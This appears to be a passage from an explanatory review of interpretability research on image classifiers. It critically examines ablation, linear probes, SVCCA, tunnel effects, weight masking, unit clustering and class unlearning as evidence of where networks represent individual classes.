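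Removing less than half of a layer barely changed accuracy, so the researchers report the results of removing half. For each layer, they separately removed 100 random halves and averaged the change in accuracy on each class.

In the digit network, accuracy fell most for the digit 7 and least for the 3. Ablating the third convolutional layer did the most damage to 2 and 7, while the damage to 1, 8 and 9 was spread more evenly over all three convolutional layers. The researchers connect the pattern for 2 and 7 with the idea that the last convolutional layer represents the most distinct features, but if so, we would expect the same pattern for every digit.

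They first interpret the gap between 7 and 3 as a sign that the network uses more of its capacity to represent a 7. They then suggest that it may instead represent the 3 more redundantly. These explanations imply nearly opposite things about how much of the network is devoted to a 3, and an average over random halves can't distinguish them.

Such an average also can't show whether a class depends on a few units or many. For example, any one of several units in a layer of 64 might be enough for the network to recognize a class, so recognition would fail only when all of them are removed.

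**Chance that removing a random half of 64 units removes every copy**

| Units that can each support the class | Random halves that remove them all |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 25% |
| 3 | 12% |
| 5 | 3% |

A class that needs one particular unit would lose all its accuracy in half of the draws and none in the others, for an average loss of about half. A class that depends slightly on all 64 units could have the same average loss, but it would lose a similar amount in every draw. The researchers had the data to distinguish the two cases by calculating the spread of the 100 results.

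The largest contrast between classes comes from the network for Japanese characters. After an ablation in the first convolutional layer, accuracy fell by 30.9 points on class 1 and 0.4 points on class 2. These figures appear to describe one random half of the layer rather than the average of 100, since the matching plots for the other two networks each come from a single draw. If so, another draw might have damaged a different class. The contrast also comes from one layer, so it can't show whether class 1 depends on that layer or would lose about as much accuracy from an ablation in any other.

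The researchers also plotted the activity of each layer in this damaged network with UMAP, with one point per image, and calculated how many of each point's six nearest neighbors belonged to the same class. This score hardly changed in the hidden layers, even though the network now mislabeled nearly a third more of the class 1 images. The mislabeled images stopped forming separate clusters only in the output layer. Class 2 images no longer formed a single cluster, yet the network's accuracy on them stayed almost the same.

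Meyes and colleagues infer that ablations affect "the whole network in a holistic manner" instead of selectively damaging parts of it. This seems to conflict with their conclusion that classes are localized. The two are compatible if damage to the first layer left class 1 recognizable in later layers but changed its activity enough that the output layer misclassified it. In that case, half of the first layer was necessary for labeling class 1 correctly but was not the only place that held information about it. The score is a coarse measure, though, because it averages over ten classes. Even if every neighbor of every class 1 image came from another class, those images would lower the score by only about ten points.

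### The ablation effect selectivity index

To find out which units matter to which classes, Meyes and colleagues also removed units one at a time and adapted the selectivity index of Morcos and colleagues to the damage. They call the result ablation effect selectivity:

AES = (largest change for any class − average change for the other classes) / (largest change for any class + average change for the other classes)

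The changes here are in class accuracy. The original index compares mean activities, which can't be negative in these networks, so its value is always between 0 and 1. Changes in accuracy can be positive or negative, which causes problems. The units in the following table are invented. Each class has 1,000 test images, so one image changes class accuracy by 0.1 percentage points.

**Invented example 6: ablation effect selectivity of four units**

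| Unit | Loss for worst-hit class (points) | Average loss for other classes (points) | AES |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 10 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0.3 | −0.1 (a gain) | 2 |
| D | 0.3 | −0.2 (a gain) | 5 |

A score is meaningful only alongside the size of the accuracy loss. Unit A is the only one that matters much to any class, yet it has the lowest score. Unit B scores 1 even though removing it changes the label of only one image. Units C and D score even higher because a small gain for the other classes shrinks the denominator. Such small effects are probably common, since the three networks lost little accuracy even when a tenth of a layer was removed. The researchers rescaled the scores to lie between 0 and 1, but this doesn't change which units rank highest.

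In the clothing network, almost three times as many neurons had their most selective effect on class 1 (trousers) as on class 2, and more than twice as many were most selective for class 1 in their activity as for class 2. The total of 17,280 neurons in each network matches the number of positions in all the feature maps after pooling, plus the 1,024 neurons in the two fully connected layers, so "neuron" here has a different sense from "unit" in a convolutional layer. By this count, each filter in the first layer supplies 196 neurons and each filter in the third layer supplies nine. The first layer therefore contains 73% of all neurons, and a few of its filters can dominate the totals for a class.

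This may also explain why the researchers found class-specific neurons in early layers, where they expected only general features. Photos in Fashion-MNIST show one centered item against a plain background, and trousers fill different parts of the frame from pullovers. A neuron that receives input from one small patch near the edge could be highly selective for a type of clothing just because of the garment's outline.

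The researchers also tested whether properties of a class predict how the network represents it. They measured how well separated each class was by applying the nearest-neighbor score to the test images themselves. Each correlation below covers ten classes, and the p-value in brackets is the chance of a correlation at least this strong if the two quantities are unrelated.

**Correlations across classes in the three networks**

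| Quantities compared | Digits | Japanese characters | Clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error before ablation and sensitivity to ablation | 0.26 (0.47) | 0.60 (0.07) | 0.48 (0.16) |
| Number of neurons selective for the class and its separation | 0.28 (0.44) | 0.30 (0.40) | 0.61 (0.06) |
| Number of neurons with the most selective effect on the class and its separation | −0.31 (0.38) | 0.50 (0.14) | 0.68 (0.03) |

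Only one of the nine correlations is significant at the usual 0.05 level. If the nine tests were independent and there were no real relationships, the chance of at least one such result would be 37%. The researchers acknowledge that ten classes are few, but they also write that the correlation of 0.61 "confirms" a relationship. The top row is the most consistent, with a positive value in every network. This suggests that classes with more errors before ablation may also be more fragile, which is a reason to subtract the class average before calling a class localized.

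### Testing the conclusion about layers and groups

The best evidence that classes are localized in specific layers is that the digits' accuracy drops follow different profiles across the convolutional layers. If 2 and 7 were simply more fragile than 1, 8 and 9, the five profiles would differ only by a constant shift or multiple. Instead, some digits peak in the third layer and others have flatter profiles, as we would expect if the effect of ablating a layer depended on the class. With 1,000 images per digit, chance in the choice of test images should shift each drop by only about 0.6 points if 4% of answers change.

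However, Meyes and colleagues did not subtract the layer and class averages or test whether what remained was larger than chance. They also trained only one network per dataset. The concentration of 7 in the third layer may be specific to that network, and the 20 retrained networks of the 2019 study make this a serious possibility. Those networks were much smaller, and the unevenness was between units rather than layers, so they don't show whether the layer where a digit is concentrated would also vary. But they are evidence against the suggestion in *Under the Hood* that the degree of localization depends on properties of the class, because all 20 learned the same ten digits.

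The claim about groups of neurons depends on how one selects the group. In the clothing network, the neurons most active for a picture of trousers formed different clusters from those most selective for trousers. The effects of ablation showed a third pattern, and Meyes and colleagues conclude that no single measure describes a unit's role. They ablated these units one at a time, so they did not test whether a whole cluster is necessary for its class. In a later interview about his dissertation with the Institute for Technologies and Management of Digital Transformation, Meyes made a stronger claim, that he could demonstrate which parts of a network are responsible for recognizing individual handwritten numbers. The 2019 ablations support this to the extent that they showed a few units in one tiny network were necessary for certain digits.

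Melander and colleagues included one of the missing controls when they ablated ResNet-50, by comparing each target class with a random other class. They scored each block by the area between the two curves of lost accuracy, relative to the area for the other class. This corrects for blocks whose ablation lowers accuracy on every class. But they combined the scores of different classes, so the results can't show whether different classes depend most on different blocks.

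Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) provide a model for the statistical test in their study of pruning, *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* They trained 30 networks without pruning and 30 more at each level of pruning. For every network, they subtracted overall accuracy from the accuracy on each class. They then used Welch's t-test, which compares the means of two samples, to check whether pruning had changed this difference.

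**ImageNet classes that pruning affected differently from the average**

| Weights removed | Overall accuracy (%) | Classes with a significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7 | – |
| 30% | 76.5 | 68 |
| 50% | 75.9 | 170 |
| 70% | 75.0 | 372 |
| 90% | 72.6 | 637 |

At a threshold of 0.05, about 50 of the 1,000 classes would pass by chance. The 68 classes that passed with 30% of the weights removed are only slightly more than chance would produce, but the 170 at 50% are far more. On CIFAR-10, only one of the ten classes differed significantly at 50%. Hooker and colleagues removed weights from the whole network during training, so their results show which classes are sensitive to losing weights, but not where the network holds those classes.

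The same design would work for layers. Researchers could remove half of each layer in 30 separately trained networks, calculate the remainder for every layer and class, and test whether its average across networks differs from zero. The average could be near zero even if each network concentrated the digit 7 in a different layer. To detect this, they would also need to calculate each network's remainders twice, once on each half of the test images. If the two halves agreed within each network but the networks disagreed with one another, this would indicate that each network concentrates the digit in particular layers, which vary from network to network.

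## At what depth each class becomes readable

Ablations test whether a network needs a layer to recognize a class. To find how many layers must process an image before a simple classifier can identify its class, researchers record each layer's activity in an intact network and test how well it predicts the class. The first layer where the class can be decoded need not be where the network stores it, since later layers usually carry the information on.

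### Linear probes

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, trained a separate probe on each of many layers in several networks. They compare probes to thermometers that take the temperature in many places at once. A probe receives a layer's activity h and calculates

class probabilities = softmax(W · h + b)

W contains a weight for each unit and class pair, b contains a constant for each class, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Training the probe adjusts only W and b, so it doesn't change the network.

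Each layer gets its information about the class only from the layer before it, so it can't contain more than that layer did, and everything the network can use is already in the image. Probes improve with depth because the layers convert this information into a form that weighted sums can use. Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference with a photo of a lion and a printout of the raw data in an image file. The printout contains more information, but only someone shown the photo would recognize the danger in time.

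In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, probe accuracy rose almost continuously from the first block to the last. The researchers averaged each unit's feature map into one number to keep the probes small.

**Accuracy of linear probes in ResNet-50, from Alain and Bengio**

| Group of blocks | Numbers given to the probe | After the group's first block (%) | After its last block (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256 | 6 | 12 |
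| 2 | 512 | 13 | 24 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 23 | 49 |
| 4 | 2,048 | 59 | 69 |

The rise from 23% to 49% within the third group is the clearest evidence, because all of the group's probes received the same number of inputs. Part of any gain between groups could come from the extra inputs. Averaging also discards the position of every edge and patch of color, which may make early layers look less informative than they are.

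Even an untrained layer can make classes easier for a probe to read. In a small untrained MNIST network, the probes' error fell from 8% to 2% across the layers, mostly at the first step that sets negative values to zero. *Linearly Separable Features in Shallow Nonlinear Networks* (2025) describes proofs that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights makes the classes in any dataset linearly separable, although the width required can be enormous. A probe's score is therefore hard to interpret without the score for the same layer in an untrained network.

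A high probe score also does not show that the network uses the information, because the probe learns its own weights and can rely on units the network does not need.

Poor probe scores can also be informative. Alain and Bengio built a network of 128 fully connected layers with a skip connection around the first half. It learned to classify digits, but the probes showed that no useful signal passed through the bypassed layers, which the network's accuracy alone would not have revealed.

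### Differences between classes

All of these scores are averages over classes. Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, compared individual classes. Singular vector canonical correlation analysis, or SVCCA, measures how similar two sets of units are:

1. Run the same images through the network and record every unit's activity, so that each unit becomes a list with one number per image.
2. Apply singular value decomposition to each set. This finds the mixtures of units along which activity varies most. Keep enough mixtures to account for 99% of the variation and discard the rest, which is mostly noise.
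3. Apply canonical correlation analysis. This finds the weighted sum of the first set's mixtures and the weighted sum of the second set's that correlate most strongly with each other. It then finds the next best pair that is uncorrelated with the first, and so on.
4. Average the correlations.

The third step doesn't account for how much a mixture varies, so without the second step, a barely active mixture would count as much as one that dominates the layer.

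Accuracy depends more on mixtures of units than on single units. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, Raghu and colleagues restricted a fully connected layer of 512 units to the 25 mixtures that matched best between two separately trained copies, and accuracy stayed nearly the same as with the whole layer. Keeping 100 well-chosen units gave lower accuracy than keeping the top 20 mixtures, so they estimate that each of those mixtures is spread over five or more units on average.

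To find when a network becomes sensitive to a class, they replaced the second set of units with the class's output score. The third step then finds the weighted sum of a layer's activity that best tracks this score, much like a linear probe. They used a version of canonical correlation that first applies a Fourier transform to each feature map, which makes the calculation practical for large convolutional layers.

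Raghu and colleagues applied SVCCA to a residual network trained on ImageNet and plotted how strongly each layer's activations correlated with the network's output for fire trucks, two breeds of terrier, huskies and Eskimo dogs. The correlation rose much earlier in the network for fire trucks than for the dogs. The two terriers had almost identical curves, as did the husky and the Eskimo dog. Raghu and colleagues conclude that fire trucks are easier to learn and that the method captures similarities between classes.

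The classes differ in how the correlation changes with depth, but this is limited evidence that different layers hold different classes. The output scores are weighted sums of the last hidden layer's activity, so every class should correlate almost perfectly with that layer. If all the curves have to meet there, a class with a higher correlation in the early layers must gain less in the later ones. The gap may also have a simple cause, such as the color red, which even the first layers can detect.

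The paired curves don't show at what depth the network can tell a husky from an Eskimo dog, either. Across all of ImageNet, the scores for these two breeds probably rise and fall together, since both are high for dogs of this type and low for teapots. A layer that detects only this type of dog would correlate with both scores without separating the breeds.

A table of probes' mistakes better shows which classes a layer can't yet separate. *The Confusion is Real* (Fröhlich, Heinlein and colleagues, 2026) presents such tables for a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100. In the second of the network's four groups of blocks, probes often labeled flatfish as "man" but did not label men as flatfish. Many of the flatfish photos show an angler holding up a catch, so the person may become readable at a shallower depth than the fish.

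Broad categories tend to become readable before specific classes. In *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, a 2025 study of ResNet-152, probes that separated animals from objects stopped improving around layer 124, while probes for 300 individual classes reached their maximum only after layer 151. This order is partly inevitable, because knowing an image's specific class is enough to know whether it shows an animal.

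### Readable at a layer or stored there

Suppose a probe on each layer of a network recognizes the following shares of two classes.

**Invented example 7: images recognized by a probe on each layer (%)**

| Layer | Fire truck | Husky |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 5 |
| 2 | 85 | 15 |
| 3 | 88 | 40 |
| 4 | 90 | 88 |

Fire trucks become readable at layer 2 and huskies at layer 4. But fire trucks are at least as readable in layers 3 and 4, so the table is not evidence that layer 2 stores them. If the network has no skip connections, ablating layer 4 would destroy recognition of both classes.

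The gain in probe score from one layer to the next is more informative than the score itself. Layer 2 adds 55 points for fire trucks and 10 for huskies, which suggests that it does something especially useful for fire trucks, although it depends on layer 1's output to do so. In a residual network, a block that added nothing to its input would leave the activity unchanged, so a probe would score as well after the block as before it. This is one reason a class can be highly readable after a residual block whose deletion barely affects the network's performance.

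A class can also be present in a layer without being readable there. Fröhlich and colleagues trained probes on a vision transformer throughout its training. Probe accuracy rose and then fell in the early blocks, but kept rising in the later ones. The pattern was the same in versions with 4, 8 and 12 blocks. Since the later blocks get all their information from the early ones, the early blocks must still have been passing on what was needed to identify the classes, but in a form that a linear probe could no longer use as well.

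### Reading a vision transformer through its own output weights

A probe's freedom to learn its own weights can be removed by using the network's output weights instead. Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023), in *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*, did this for seven vision transformers. The output layer has a list of weights for each class, which can be treated as a direction in the space of possible activities. Normally, the network compares these directions only with the class token, the extra token from which it takes its answer, and only after the last block. But all tokens have the same length in every block, so the same comparison is possible anywhere:

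class scores = output weights × activity of the token

The researchers then ranked the classes by score and calculated

identifiability = 1 − (number of classes ranked above the correct one / number of classes)

A score of 1 means the correct class comes first. With 1,000 classes, a score of 0.9 means that 100 other classes rank above it, so even when the average score is high, many classes can still rank above the correct one.

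Average identifiability increased over the blocks in all seven models, for both the class token and the image tokens, which represent patches of the image. Tokens for patches that showed the object became identifiable earlier than those for the background, though both scored highly in deep blocks. By the last block, the correct class ranked first for 52% to 90% of image tokens, depending on the model. These are averages over classes, so they don't show whether fire trucks become identifiable in an earlier block than huskies.

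The study also examined which steps add class information. Attention, which moves information between tokens, contributed more weakly but began earlier and reached more tokens. The fully connected steps, which process each token separately, contributed most near the end, with their influence peaking in block 11 of 12 in ViT-B/32. Block 11 is the last block where a fully connected step's changes to the image tokens can still reach the class token, through attention in block 12.

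Some hidden units in block 11 have outgoing weights that point towards several related classes. The weights of one unit in ViT-B/32 point towards wolf spiders, garden spiders, barn spiders, harvestmen and spider webs, and those of another point towards rackets and four kinds of ball. These are hand-picked examples, and the researchers did not ablate the units.

In causal tests on ViT-B/32, blocking attention from each image token to all other image tokens cut the share of image tokens that identified the class in the last block from 60.73% to 0.12%, about what guessing would give. Blocking attention between the image tokens and the class token did not change this share. An image token therefore needs information from other image tokens, but not from the class token, to develop a readable class.

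Removing part of the picture had a smaller effect. Without the background tokens, identifiability in the object's tokens fell from 71.91% to 44.70%. Without the object's tokens, identifiability in the background tokens fell from 56.24% to 38.68%, so the model can often infer a class from its usual surroundings. All of these tests measured how readable the class was after the intervention, so they show what makes a class readable but not in which block the network needs it.

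Another experiment gives evidence that the network uses this information. The researchers estimated how much each image token helped move the class token towards the correct class, then removed tokens starting with the least helpful. Removing up to 60% of them left accuracy unchanged or improved it. Linear probes identified classes more accurately in some inner layers, but their scores did not significantly predict which tokens mattered. The researchers' method had an advantage in this comparison because it ranked tokens by how the class score would respond to more attention, while the probes ranked them only by how readable the class was. The difference in results may come from measuring that response rather than from using the output weights.

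Using the network's own weights has a drawback too, because they are fitted to the form activity takes at the end of the network. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives an example from a classifier of particle jets. The output step separated the classes well only after the first of the two final blocks, where the area under the curve jumped by 0.862. Guessing scores 0.5 on this measure and the maximum is 1, so the score before the jump must have been below 0.14. The output step was therefore putting most pairs of jets in the wrong order. Reversing the order would have separated the classes fairly well, so class information was present before the block where it seemed to appear.

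The depth at which a class emerges can also vary between images. *Looking Beyond The Top-1* (2024) applied output weights to the class token of a vision transformer and recorded when each of its top-ranked classes settled into its final rank. The top class tended to settle first, followed by the second and then the lower ranks. "Husky" might therefore settle earlier for a photo of a husky than for a photo of an Eskimo dog, where it ranks second.

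Training can also shift the depth. Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, fine-tuned ViT-B/16 on blurred images. On new blurred images, the correct class then took the lead in an earlier layer, on average, than in the original model. Training on noisy images had a similar but weaker effect. The layer where a class emerges therefore depends partly on the photo and the training, and only an average over many images can characterize the class.

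### Late layers that add little separation

In some networks, the classes are almost fully readable well before the final layer. Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023), in *The Tunnel Effect*, divide such networks into an extractor, which makes the classes linearly separable, and a tunnel, which compresses the extractor's output. They place the start of the tunnel at the first layer where a probe reaches 95% of the network's final accuracy.

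In a 19-layer VGG, this was layer 7 for CIFAR-10 and layer 8 for CIFAR-100. In a 34-layer residual network, it was layer 20 for CIFAR-10 and layer 29 for CIFAR-100. Tunnels were shorter when the network had more classes to learn. Making a fully connected network deeper lengthened the tunnel but not the extractor.

The threshold applies to average accuracy, so some classes may still be unreadable at the start of the tunnel. On CIFAR-100, for example, a probe could reach 95% of the final accuracy while five typical classes were still completely unreadable.

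Inside the tunnel, the representations of images in the same class become more alike, and the classes move further apart. Researchers call the extreme form neural collapse, which *Topological Neural Collapse* (2026) describes as the disappearance of within-class variation in the last layer. The tunnel also discards information about things the network was not trained to recognize. When Masarczyk and colleagues trained probes on classes from a different dataset, the probes usually performed best on the last layer before the tunnel.

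The network still depends on the tunnel, even though the tunnel adds little separation between classes. A new probe could already read the classes from an earlier layer, but the network performed much worse when the researchers reset the tunnel's layers to their weights from before training.

To test whether tunnels are class-specific, Masarczyk and colleagues trained a VGG-19 on five CIFAR-10 classes and then on the other five. They saved the extractor and tunnel after each task, then swapped the tunnels. Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, repeated the experiment with a ResNet-18 and two sets of 50 classes from ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

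**Accuracy (%) with a task's own tunnel and with the other task's tunnel**

| Study | Image size (pixels) | Task 1, own tunnel | Task 1, swapped | Task 2, own tunnel | Task 2, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masarczyk and colleagues | 32 × 32 | 92.0 | 92.5 | 93.9 | 93.7 |
| Harun and colleagues | 32 × 32 | 64.0 | 37.6 | 68.2 | 23.8 |
| Harun and colleagues | 224 × 224 | 74.4 | 54.3 | 78.0 | 46.1 |

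In the first study, the swap made almost no difference, which suggests that the late layers (the tunnel) held nothing specific to the five classes they were trained on. The evidence is limited because the second tunnel's training started from the first tunnel's weights. Those weights may have needed little change, since the extractor could learn to represent the new classes in a form the tunnel could already use. Masarczyk and colleagues also found that a tunnel trained on fewer classes did poorly on a task with more.

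In the second study, each task had 50 classes, and swapping the tunnels (the late layers) lowered accuracy by 20 to 44 points. The late layers had clearly learned something that suited one set of classes better than the other. But these sets are too large to show whether any single class depends on the late layers more than others do.

Harun and colleagues also found that not all networks have tunnels. They measured a tunnel's strength by how much accuracy on unfamiliar datasets fell between the best layer and the second-to-last one. Of 64 networks, 39 had strong tunnels, 13 medium, 8 weak and 4 negligible. More classes, higher resolution and random variations of the training images all weakened the tunnels. Among eight widely used models trained on ImageNet, only the two versions of ResNet-50 had tunnels, and these were weak.

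Results from networks trained on small images and few classes are a poor guide to larger classifiers. In Alain and Bengio's ResNet-50, probe accuracy rose from 49% at the end of the third group to 69% by the last block. The classes of many ImageNet photos therefore become readable only in the final blocks. This leaves more room for classes to differ in depth than in a CIFAR-10 network with a long tunnel, meaning a run of later layers that add little to probe accuracy.

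Sciandra, Fonio and Esposito (2026), in *Simplifying Neural Networks During Training*, used the tunnel effect to shrink networks. After every epoch, they divided the variation within classes by the variation between classes in each layer. In late layers this ratio fell during training, and once the pattern had been stable for 15 epochs, they replaced those layers with a simple classifier and continued training. This removed 35.2% to 94.2% of the parameters. Across 21 combinations of network and dataset, the shortened networks were about as accurate as the full ones.

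The networks could therefore learn these tasks without the removed layers, although the remaining layers had time to adapt to their absence. The exact cut, which applies to all classes together, could also shift by a layer when only the randomness of training changed. A one-layer difference between two classes in a single network is therefore weak evidence about either class.

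## Whether a class occupies a separable part of the network

If a class had a part of the network to itself, removing that part would make the network lose only its ability to recognize that class. The sets of 20 units that Bau and colleagues found for each scene class came close to this, although classes shared many of the units. Besides a set of whole units in one layer, a separable part could be a set of individual weights scattered over the network, or a group of units with strong connections to one another.

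### Learning which weights a class needs

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, looked for separable parts among individual weights. They compared units to wires, since two functions can pass signals through the same unit using different weights. A network has too many weights to test every subset, so they used training to find a subset.

The trained network's weights stay frozen. Each weight gets one adjustable number, l, which determines the probability of keeping it:

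probability of keeping the weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−l))

This probability starts at 0.9 for every weight. At each step, a random draw turns every weight on or off, and training then adjusts the values of l to reduce

loss = classification loss + α × (sum of all l)

The classification loss favors keeping weights that help with the task, and the second term favors dropping the rest. An on-off choice gives training no gradient to follow, so the researchers treat it as smooth when computing updates. After training, they keep weights with a probability above 0.5 and set the others to zero. The mask can remove weights but can't rescale them, which limits how much it can change the network's behavior. To choose α, they raise it until accuracy on the full task begins to fall, then lower it slightly.

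They applied this to two CIFAR-10 classifiers, a small convolutional network and a 110-layer residual network. They trained a control mask on all ten classes, then ten more masks, each with a different class left out. The mask trained without airplanes should drop any weight used only to recognize airplanes. They kept the control mask on the output layer, because otherwise the new mask could have simply disconnected the airplane output.

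Accuracy on the left-out class fell by 40% to 60% in the small network and by almost 100% in the residual network, while accuracy on the other classes barely changed. The networks then often labeled airplanes as birds or ships, which also tend to have a blue background. Leaving out cats improved recognition of dogs, and vice versa.

This is good evidence that a network can need certain weights to recognize one class but not the others. But it does not show that those weights are in any one layer, because the masks covered all the feature layers at once. Veit and colleagues found that a 110-layer residual network lost almost no accuracy on CIFAR-10 when they deleted an ordinary block. If the two networks are alike, the weights that matter to only one class are probably spread over many blocks.

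Dropout increased the separation. Without it, the small network's losses on the left-out classes were roughly 30% to 40% smaller. Zhou and colleagues found that dropout made classes depend less on single units. That finding is compatible with greater separation if dropout gives a class more weights of its own but spreads them over many units.

The way the masks are trained may exaggerate the damage. When airplane images are left out, the network still calculates an airplane score. Lowering that score makes the correct answer more probable for every remaining image, so training pushes the mask to suppress the airplane score as well as to drop weights that the other classes don't use. Leaving the airplane score out of the loss would remove the pressure to suppress it.

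Redundancy is a second complication, because a mask finds one set of weights that is enough for a task, and other sets may also be enough. In another experiment, Csordás and colleagues trained networks to add two separate pairs of numbers. They trained a mask for one of the sums and removed every hidden-layer weight it had kept. With the input and output layers intact, the networks still got both sums right about 90% of the time. The weights that the airplane-free mask drops may therefore include some that the network normally uses, but doesn't strictly need, to recognize birds and ships.

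The small CIFAR-10 network seems to have had little redundancy, at least without dropout. When the researchers trained two masks for the same pair of classes, both masks kept 93% of the weights that either one kept. The researchers also checked whether masking changes a network's computation, since earlier work had shown that masking alone can make a network with random weights perform a task. They masked roughly half of a network and left the other half whole. The halves still worked together with little loss in nearly every case, which suggests that masking had not changed the computation much.

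### Groups of closely connected units

Another approach divides the network into groups without using the classes, then checks whether any group serves one class. In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) linked units to each other, setting the strength of each link by the size of the weights between the two units in one version and by the correlation between their activities in another. They then used spectral clustering, which divides the units so that links are strong within groups and weak between them. They set the number of groups to 16 in small networks and 32 in ImageNet networks, and split any group that spanned several layers into one piece per layer.

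For each piece, they set all the weights into and out of its units to zero and measured the drop in accuracy on each class. They used the range, meaning the largest class accuracy drop minus the smallest, to measure how unevenly the damage fell. They repeated this for 19 random groups with the same number of units in the same layer. This control matters because any ablation hurts some classes more than others. To compare a group's result x with the average m of its random counterparts, they calculated

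score = 2x / (x + m)

A score of 1 means no difference, and the maximum is 2. The scores in the table are averages for groups based on weights across the whole network.

**Ablating connected groups compared with random groups, from Hod and colleagues**

| Network | Images | Score for overall accuracy drop | Score for range of class accuracy drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | MNIST | 1.12 | 0.70 |
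| Small convolutional | MNIST | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| VGG | CIFAR-10 | 0.68 | 0.41 |
| VGG-16 | ImageNet | 1.21 | 0.79 |
| ResNet18 | ImageNet | 0.93 | 0.96 |

In all five networks, the typical connected group affected the classes more evenly than a random group did. The evidence is clearest in VGG-16, where connected groups did more damage overall than random ones, which would normally widen the range across classes, but the range was about a third narrower. The CIFAR-10 VGG is a partial exception, because more of its groups had an unusually wide range than expected by chance, even though the average was low. The scores for ResNet18 are harder to interpret, because chance alone produces a wide range across ImageNet's classes, which pulls the score towards 1.

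The researchers generated an image to activate each group as strongly as possible. In most networks, these images activated connected groups more than random ones, so the units in a connected group tended to respond to related features. But the network's answers were rarely more concentrated on one class for the connected groups' images than for the random groups' images.

The result is evidence that classes don't occupy tightly connected clusters of units, but a class could still depend on a particular set of units. For example, the units that Bau and colleagues found for ski resorts include units for snow and houses. There is little reason to expect these units to be closely connected, or to be active together in photos of anything else, so this kind of clustering would probably put them in different groups.

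Watanabe, Hiramatsu and Kashino (2018), in *Understanding Community Structure in Layered Neural Networks*, reached a similar result with a small network. They grouped units in the same layer into a community if the units had similar patterns of positive and negative connections to the neighboring layers. To measure a community's effect on a class, they fixed its units at their average activity and calculated how much the output for that class changed.

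Watanabe and colleagues first tested the method on data generated by three independent networks, and it correctly recovered three separate communities per layer. They then trained a network to recognize ten kinds of simple diagram, such as hearts, arrows and crosses. The output units separated into ten communities, one per class, as they would in any classifier. Hidden communities usually contributed to several classes. One in the first hidden layer mainly affected the outputs for rectangles, crosses, ribbons and pairs of lines, and received most of its input from two short diagonal strips near the edges of the image. A few were more specialized, including one in the second hidden layer that mainly affected the output for ribbons. Since the method had found separate parts when they existed, the overlap is probably a property of the trained network. However, the study measured changes in output,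 not losses of accuracy.

### Editing a classifier to forget a class

Class unlearning means editing a trained classifier so that it stops recognizing one class but still recognizes the rest. Interest in it comes largely from privacy law, which can require a company to delete someone's data and its influence on a model. The standard of comparison is a network retrained from scratch without the class, but retraining for every request usually takes too much computation.

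A common way to make a classifier forget a class is to give that class's images random wrong labels and briefly continue training on these and the other images. A variant called SalUn updates only the weights with the largest gradients for the unwanted class, on the theory that these weights are the most relevant to it. If the theory is right, SalUn finds where the network holds a class.

Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, compared many such methods. Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, tested SalUn's choice of weights in a ResNet-18. In one experiment, they froze the last group of blocks and the output layer, so only the earlier layers, which hold about a quarter of the weights, could change. The last row of the table comes from this experiment, and the other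 rows come from Gao and colleagues.

**Accuracy (%) after editing different parts of a classifier to forget one class**

| Weights edited | CIFAR-10, forgotten class | CIFAR-10, other classes | CIFAR-100, forgotten class | CIFAR-100, other classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.0 | 94.0 | 74.4 | 74.6 |
| All, using random labels | 0 | 92.9 | 0 | 72.3 |
| Largest gradients (SalUn) | 0 | 93.2 | 0 | 73.0 |
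| Output layer only | 0 | About 93 | – | – |
| Earlier layers only | 0–4 | – | 0–4 | 72–74 |

*Decoupled Distillation to Erase* (2025) treats the choice of which layers to change as a practical problem. Its method freezes the output layer and trains only the feature layers to forget a class. Under the same restriction, one competing method badly damaged overall performance, which suggests that it had previously worked mainly by changing the output layer.

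Habbati and colleagues also replaced SalUn's selection with a random half of the weights. Accuracy on the forgotten class still fell to zero, and linear probes on the last hidden layer recovered the class equally well after either edit. They repeated this for ten classes in each dataset, with three random seeds, and used an equivalence test because failing to find a difference would not show that the results were equivalent.

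The weights that SalUn selected were hardly specific to the class. The researchers measured the overlap between two selections as the number of weights in both divided by the number in either. Two random selections of half the weights would have an overlap of about 0.33. On CIFAR-10, the overlap was 0.397 between selections for two different classes, and 0.395 between a selection for one class and a selection for all the others together. Most of the gradient was in the late layers, but this was also true when the researchers calculated it for the classes that the network was supposed to keep. Large gradients in late layers are therefore a general property of this network and don't show that the unwanted class is located there.

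### Why a successful edit does not locate the class

Lowering the bias of a classifier's zebra output by 1,000 would stop the network from ever predicting "zebra", and its accuracy on other classes would stay the same or improve slightly. This edit changes a single number, which holds no information about what zebras look like. An edit can block a class at any point its signal has to pass.

The table shows the same thing in trained networks. Editing only the output layer removed a class, and so did editing only the earlier layers with the output layer frozen. A successful edit therefore doesn't show where the class is located, because by that reasoning it would be entirely in both places. Changing early weights alters the input to later layers, so training the early layers can change the features they produce for airplanes until the unchanged output layer no longer classifies them as airplanes.

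Ablation is less open to this objection because it sets chosen units to zero without any training that could teach the network to suppress the class. The learned masks of Csordás and colleagues fall in between, since training can only remove weights but can select the removals that best suppress the class.

Researchers often point out that forgotten classes remain decodable. In the study by Gao and colleagues, a linear probe still recognized 92.6% of images from the forgotten CIFAR-10 class after unlearning with SalUn. As with relearning, the fair comparison is a network that never learned the class, and only the excess over that network's result is evidence that information about the class remains. A probe on such a network recognized 77.4% of images from the class in the same study, and 91.8% in the experiments of Habbati and colleagues.

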